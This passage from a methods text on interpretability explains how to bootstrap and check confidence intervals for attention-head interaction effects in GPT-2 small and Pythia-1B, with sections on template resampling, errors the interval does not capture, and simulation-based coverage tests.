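Li and colleagues also count only distinct prompts as samples. Three of their four letter arrangements allow only one prompt for each number of Bs. They ran each of these prompts 96 times, but repeated runs give no information about other prompts, so for these arrangements they report differences in score between sets of heads without intervals. The fourth arrangement shuffles the letters at random, which does provide distinct prompts. There, sets of eight heads from their search beat sets from a simple attribution ranking by 0.039 on a combined score, with an interval from 0.015 to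 0.065.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) also bootstraps clusters in a patching experiment. The study combined test items with random seeds to get 400 observations. Patching three layers of Pythia-1B raised the probability of the right answer from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in a control condition. The confidence interval for the share of this gap recovered runs from 84.2 to 111.7 percent. Treating all 400 observations as independent would probably have made the interval narrower, because different seeds reuse the same items.

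When prompts come from templates and the claim is about new templates, the researcher has to resample whole templates, but this works poorly when there are only a few. With 15 templates, a percentile interval would be about 12 percent too narrow even if the template averages were normally distributed. With four, it would be about half as wide as it should be. Calculating one average per template and using the t distribution is safer, but with four templates the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

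### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts only for what varies between repetitions of the procedure. Li and colleagues' bootstrap keeps the selected heads and the replacement activations fixed, so their intervals apply only to those heads and replacements. A researcher who picked the heads on the same prompts needs the correction for selection described earlier, and one who reports many pairs needs the correction for simultaneous intervals.

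The interval also does not account for truncation bias, aliasing, any rounding bias shared by all runs, or the choice of ablation, because resampling the prompts does not change them.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of ablation matters by applying eight combinations of ablation and patching methods to the same heads. The smallest share of the effect that ablation removed ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across letter arrangements. They repeated methods that drew random replacements 12 times and reported that variation separately from the prompt intervals. Differences between methods should also be compared separately, because averaging them into one interval would mix several definitions of the interaction.

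### Checking coverage on a small model

The most direct way to test confidence intervals is to check how often they contain a known true value, which requires a case small enough to measure completely. A researcher could choose eight heads of GPT-2 small, leave the other 136 intact, and run all 256 subsets of the eight on 2,000 prompts. The 512,000 runs would take about four minutes at the speed Gong and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues ran all 256 subsets of several eight-head groups to check their search method, so the approach is practical.

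The researcher stores every output in a table and calculates the exact index of each pair, averaged over the 2,000 prompts, as the true value for the test. To simulate a real study, the researcher draws, for example, 100 prompts with replacement and a few random orders or subsets for each, then calculates an estimate and its interval from the stored outputs. The researcher can repeat this 1,000 times without running the model again.

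If the 95 percent intervals work, about 950 of the 1,000 repetitions will produce an interval that contains the true value. The measured coverage has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so 94 percent is acceptable but 88 percent is too low. The researcher should also compare the average reported standard error with the actual standard deviation of the estimates, as Mayer and Wüthrich did. Each pair should be checked separately, because overall coverage can look right when intervals are far too wide for some pairs and too narrow for others.

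The simulation has to copy the structure of the planned study. If the planned study reuses its subsets across prompts, each simulated study must draw a new set of subsets and reuse it across prompts. If the claim is about new templates, each simulated study should draw whole templates.

Estimation is easier with eight heads than with 144. A given pair is adjacent in one of every four orders with eight heads and one of every 72 with 144, so the test should match the planned number of updates per pair rather than the number of orders. States that are rare with 144 heads are also more common with eight. The state with all other heads intact, for example, has a Shapley weight of 1/7 with eight heads and 1/143 with 144, so an interval that works for eight heads may fail for 144.

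An artificial metric can test the larger case. Liu and colleagues compare estimators on functions of 40 to 160 components, built from terms that each add a fixed amount when all their members are intact. A simple formula gives the true values without running every subset. For pairs, a term with $t$ members and coefficient $c$ contributes $c/(t-1)$ to the Shapley interaction index of every pair inside it. For example, a five-head term worth 2.0 logits adds 0.5 to each of its ten pairs. Repeating the 1,000 simulated studies with 144 artificial components, and interactions as rare as the researcher expects, shows whether the planned number of runs is enough for reliable intervals.
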